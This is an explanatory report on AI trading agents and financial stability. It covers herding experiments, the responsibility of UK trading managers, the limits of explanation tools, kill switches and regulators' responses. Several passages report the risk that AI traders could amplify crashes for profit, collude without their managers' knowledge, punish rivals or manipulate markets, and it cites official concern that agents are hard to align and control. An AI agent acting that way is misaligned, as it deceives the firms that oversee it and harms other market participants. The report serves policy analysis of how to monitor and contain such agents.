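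The language models followed their own signal 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). Information cascades, in which participants ignore their own signals and copy earlier trades, appeared in 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the humans'. However, the models could herd when Hansen and Lee explicitly guided them to maximise profit and copying was the profitable choice. A trading firm is likely to give its agent the goal of maximising profit.

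This is good evidence that language models are less inclined than people to copy others, but Hall was mainly worried that similar models would reach the same decision independently. Participants in the experiment receive separate private signals, which removes much of this risk there. A thousand agents reading the same news with the same model could all sell at once without watching one another. Wang and Saxena's simulated collapses had a similar cause, since the agents shared a stop-loss level and did not need to copy one another. In November 2026 Michael Barr, a US Federal Reserve governor, raised the same concern about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026).

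A better test of Hall's view would vary how many different models trade in the same market. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) used a suitable design, comparing 14 language models first in markets where every agent ran on the same model and then in markets of 24 agents split evenly between two models. If Hall is right, prices should be less stable in the single-model markets, at least after a surprise. The test would also need to include a crisis. As of October 2026, no experiment had tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*.

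The Bank of England is trying to fill this gap. A parliamentary committee had accused it of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Breeden rejected this in a letter and said testing would focus on herding that could amplify selloffs, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a joint study with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) has language models manage investment portfolios in a simulated market and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules.

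The poster for BIS's *Project Logos* lists its research questions, including what makes the agents' decisions correlated, whether the agents amplify shocks under stress, and which interventions change their behaviour. Breeden suggested that the work could also explore whether to build public policy goals into the agents' objectives, or whether the market needs safeguards similar to circuit breakers. The project was still under way in late November 2026 and had not yet produced results that could settle the argument about herding. Its agents are portfolio managers, so they are closer to Val than to Flo.

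## Responsibility and supervision of AI traders by firms and regulators

Someone at the firm has to decide whether an agent may trade, whatever the tests show. Hall holds the trading manager responsible for that decision because the manager could have chosen a simpler model. Suppose a simple program sells 1,000 shares whenever the price falls by 2%, and a deep network does the same on almost every such day but sells 50,000 after one rare pattern of prices. The manager can't defend the large sale by saying that the network usually behaves like the simple program, because choosing the network meant accepting what it does in rare cases.

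This rule also removes an incentive for managers to avoid learning about their models, because ignorance does not excuse them. David Geale, an executive director of the FCA, made the same point about ignorance at a parliamentary hearing on 15 October 2025, where Hall also gave evidence. According to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Geale said that "I did not understand it" is not a defence. The FCA had already taken enforcement action in a case where a firm in the market for high-cost, short-term loans did not adequately understand what its algorithm was doing. He knew of no similar intervention over AI.

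Hall told the committee that nobody fully understands what happens inside these models, so how well a manager needs to understand them should depend on the stakes. For a material risk, the manager's understanding has to be "almost full", while an AI research assistant requires much less. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the FCA, which Hall had announced in his Exeter speech, only 34% of firms said they fully understood the AI they used, and 46% said they partly did. Firms rated about 70% of their uses as low-impact, so their incomplete understanding mattered less than it would for trading.

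Taken literally, Hall's standard might rule out any deep trading agent with large positions, but he seems to accept that limits and tests can make up for some of the missing understanding. He suggested that firms put bounds on the model, check it for unexpected behavior, compare it with a simplified version of itself and have a kill switch.

### Why one explanation can fit two models

Managers often rely on software that explains a network's decisions in simpler terms. Hall supported this work but warned that one explanation can fit several subtly different models. He mentioned a common technique based on Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs. The software adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages these changes over every possible order.

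Two hypothetical models watch for a falling price and for heavy trading. Model A sells 100 shares for each signal it sees. Model B sells 200 shares if it sees both signals and otherwise does nothing. When both signals appear, each model sells 200 shares. In model A, each signal adds 100 shares whichever comes first. In model B, the first signal adds nothing and the second adds 200, so each signal adds an average of 100 across the two possible orders. Explanations based on these averages are identical for the two models, but if the price falls in quiet trading, model A sells 100 shares and model B sells none.

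A manager could find this difference by testing more market states, but no one can test every combination of hundreds of inputs, and an input that barely matters in calm markets may matter a great deal in a crisis. Hall gave the committee an example from 2008. Banks had packaged mortgages together on the assumption that few borrowers would default at the same time. When borrowers across the United States defaulted together, the firms that had not realised how much depended on that assumption lost the most.

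### Monitoring an agent and switching it off

Hall wanted constant monitoring and a kill switch because neither training nor explanation makes a network fully predictable. But people may be too slow to use the switch, because an agent that sends 1,000 orders a second will send another 5,000 if its manager takes five seconds to react. A firm needs to decide in advance what counts as erratic, such as exceeding a set daily loss or number of orders per minute, and let a separate program stop the agent.

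Stopping an agent does not remove the risk of the positions it already holds. Someone still has to decide whether to keep them or sell them into a falling market. Stopping an agent that normally quotes prices also leaves other traders with one fewer counterparty, and the effect is greater if several firms stop their agents at once.

Hall's less dangerous option was to use deep learning to find trading signals and a simpler algorithm to act on them. For example, a network might rate a share from −1 to 1, and a fixed rule could multiply that rating by 1,000 to set the number of shares to buy or sell. No order could exceed 1,000 shares, however wrong the network was. The fixed rule also can't learn to punish rivals or to profit from a crash. But if many firms' networks find the same signal, their simple algorithms will still trade in the same direction.

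This design may also earn less than a network that controls the whole trade, so competition could discourage firms from using it. Oliver Blower, chief executive of the fintech company VoxSmart, responded to Hall that investment banks should not ignore AI. But his example was for bond desks to gather information from across the bank and use AI to help with pricing, which does not require an AI trader.

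### What UK rules already required

When Hall spoke in 2024, UK firms with trading algorithms already had to follow RTS 6, a set of detailed technical standards retained from EU law. They had to test an algorithm before using it and after any substantial change, and make sure it would not contribute to disorderly trading. They also had to monitor trading in real time, review their systems every year, and have a kill function that could immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders.

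The senior managers regime adds personal accountability. Geale said somebody at each firm must be accountable for its activities, including the technology it deploys. This could be the chief executive, the chief risk officer or the head of a business unit. He doubted AI needed a separate senior manager role and thought the FCA already had the necessary tools.

Several of Hall's proposals restate duties that firms already had. His main additions were to test AI traders alongside other learning agents, search them for hidden incentives to amplify shocks, and train them repeatedly on the rule book. A regulator could treat these additions as good practice under the existing testing rules, which would support his view that new conduct rules might be unnecessary.

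Supervisors may still find the existing duties hard to enforce. Geale said his supervisors were not coders and would not examine individual models. They ask what a firm expected to happen, what did happen and what controls it has. He mentioned complaints and ombudsman cases as warning signs, but these are more useful for loans and savings accounts than for trading agents. A trader who sells at a worse price because two agents have learned to compete less will probably never find out, and so will not complain.

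A manager may also have no control over when the model changes. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record members saying that outside suppliers sometimes update their models at short notice. The members come from banks, technology companies and universities, and they advise the Bank and the FCA but do not speak for either. On Hall's reasoning, the manager is still responsible, having chosen the supplier, but a firm can't retest a model before an update it doesn't know about.

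### Who acts on risks across the market

At the October 2025 hearing, Hall distinguished two risks. The first was that a firm's model has a flaw that appears only when conditions change, which he saw mainly as the manager's responsibility. The second, which he had illustrated with Val, was that successful AI traders leave the market dependent on one kind of model. He admitted that the FPC would find the second risk hard to monitor.

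Hall said the AI that firms had already adopted posed no systemic risk, so the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) had made no recommendations. Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that the Bank would tend to raise concerns first with the firms involved and then with regulators. In the transcript, however, Hall described firms and their regulators together as the first line of defence, and said FPC recommendations would follow if a risk became systemic. The FPC can formally recommend new legislation to the Treasury.

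Legislation takes time, as the FPC's experience with technology suppliers shows. In 2021 it concluded that finance's dependence on a few suppliers was a material risk, and the Bank asked for a new regime to oversee them. The regime has existed since 2024, but in October 2025 Geale said nobody yet knew which companies it would cover. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of July 2026, the FPC was still stressing the importance of making the regime operational.

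Hall also relied on system-wide stress tests, in which the Bank asks many firms how they would respond to the same shock and works out how their responses would affect one another. This is the right kind of test for herding because no single firm can see the combined effect of everyone's sales. When an MP asked whether he had planned for an AI-driven crash, Hall said that the first system-wide test had not been about AI but that a later one could be. The second test is about private markets, such as private credit.

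Another MP, Chris Coghlan, suggested that monitoring was futile because competition would push firms to use AI anyway. Hall replied that the FPC's job is to make sure the system can withstand shocks. Events in 2026 give this answer some support. When war in the Middle East unsettled markets, hedge funds reduced their borrowing and amplified the moves in UK government bonds. The market coped, partly because pension-related investment funds and money market funds had become more resilient. This resilience would help whether people or machines were selling, so regulators can benefit from it without predicting how AI traders will behave.

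### The case for stronger safeguards

The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, called for regulators to do more. According to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026), the MPs asked the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, and asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how much senior managers must understand about the AI they oversee. The request for guidance exposes a weakness in relying on existing duties, because even if "I did not understand it" is no defence, managers still need to know how much understanding is enough.

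The official responses came out on 16 April, according to UK Parliament's *AI in financial services* (2025). The Bank told the committee that it was working to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. Such tests can show whether a bank would recover if an AI supplier failed, but not how trading agents would respond to a fall in prices. Breeden's promise to test for herding is closer to what Hall wanted.

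In June 2026, Breeden doubted that people could be involved in every action an agent takes. The arithmetic supports this doubt, since someone who had to approve 1,000 trades an hour would have 3.6 seconds for each. Hall, however, asked managers to oversee an agent and be able to stop it, which does not depend on approving every trade.

Breeden's stronger argument against relying on managers alone was that the question was no longer only whether firms could use their models well, but also whether the financial system could observe and contain the models' combined behaviour. She suggested exploring market-wide safeguards that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also said that more sophisticated accountability rules might be needed. A news report carried by Euronext called this a potential shift after years of insistence that existing frameworks were sufficient.

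The speed of a crisis is another reason to put safeguards in place in advance. In *AI Trading Risks "Swift and Vicious" Crises*, the director of the Systemic Risk Centre, which is funded by the UK government, told Moore that crises driven by AI trading could move too fast for central banks that lack the latest technology. Hall's sequence of firms, regulators and then recommendations could deal with a risk that builds up over years, but it would be too slow to stop a ten-minute crash.

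Barr, of the US Federal Reserve, described a similar problem in banking in the November 2026 speech *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. AI agents could move customers' deposits as soon as they detect a better interest rate or a sign of trouble, so a bank run could develop within minutes. Barr also said self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026).

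金融界's *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026), in Chinese, reports Barr's safeguards, which include checking that a customer has consented to a specific action, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on both rules and values. The consent check is designed for bank accounts and would do little to stop a fund's own agent from trading badly. The other two are similar to Hall's risk limits and his idea of training an agent on the rule book. Barr's warning therefore adds urgency to Hall's proposals more than it offers an alternative.

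### Doubts about kill switches and new risks

At their February 2026 meeting, members of the AI Consortium said that AI agents might make decisions too quickly for the usual kill switches, circuit breakers and procedures for alerting senior staff. Some also feared that a kill switch could cause damage, for example by shutting down a faulty system that also handles payments.

A market-wide switch that applied only when faulty AI models were to blame would require someone to identify the cause during a crash, when a model error and a sensible response to bad news can look the same. An ordinary circuit breaker is more practical because it responds to a price move, whatever the cause, though it also stops people who urgently need to sell.

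Some members asked whether AI-driven markets posed any risks that algorithmic trading did not. Others answered that AI differs in scale and is non-deterministic, so it may respond differently to the same input. A traditional algorithm that passes a test will pass again under identical conditions, but a non-deterministic agent may not. If an agent makes a dangerous trade in 1% of runs, a firm needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. This is a reason to test agents more heavily, but it doesn't by itself show that they need different rules.

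By June the consortium was paying more attention to the whole market. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for that month record a proposal to keep agents' actions within clearly defined limits. Members also proposed that supervisors ask whether the wider system can observe, test and contain agents, much as Breeden argued later that month. They preferred war games, which explore how things might go wrong, to forecasts of particular outcomes. Some wanted firms to report AI incidents in a standard form so that others could learn from them. These reports would help with a problem that Hall's proposals leave open, since a manager who sees only one firm's agent can't tell whether other firms' agents are failing in the same way.

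### What the FPC has taken up

In April 2025, the FPC warned that AI models might cause or amplify shocks for profit and might collude without their manager's knowledge, according to The Guardian's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit* (2025). Hall had seen both dangers in Flo, but the warning was the collective view of the committee, which has about a dozen members including him.

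In July 2026 the FPC reported that trading firms were using more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding and surveillance, and not yet for fully autonomous trading. Firms found it hard to predict what the systems would do and to set reliable bounds on them. The committee thought firms might hand over more decisions to AI if it began to outperform traditional models in tests. Like Breeden, it asked whether regulators had the information and powers to contain the combined behaviour of many agents. Bank of England staff were studying agentic trading in depth, alongside the simulations in Project Logos.

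Hall also wanted regulators to work with AI safety experts. Breeden has since called for central banks to use the model testing of AI security institutes, the government bodies that examine advanced AI. This would help with general problems such as deception, but the institutes' tests are not designed to show how an agent affects market prices.

The FPC's concern about control had grown by 26 November, when it published the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The committee said recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to align and control individual agents and groups of agents. In its summary, it linked these developments mainly to cyber and operational risk, and to firms' growing dependence on the same technology and suppliers.
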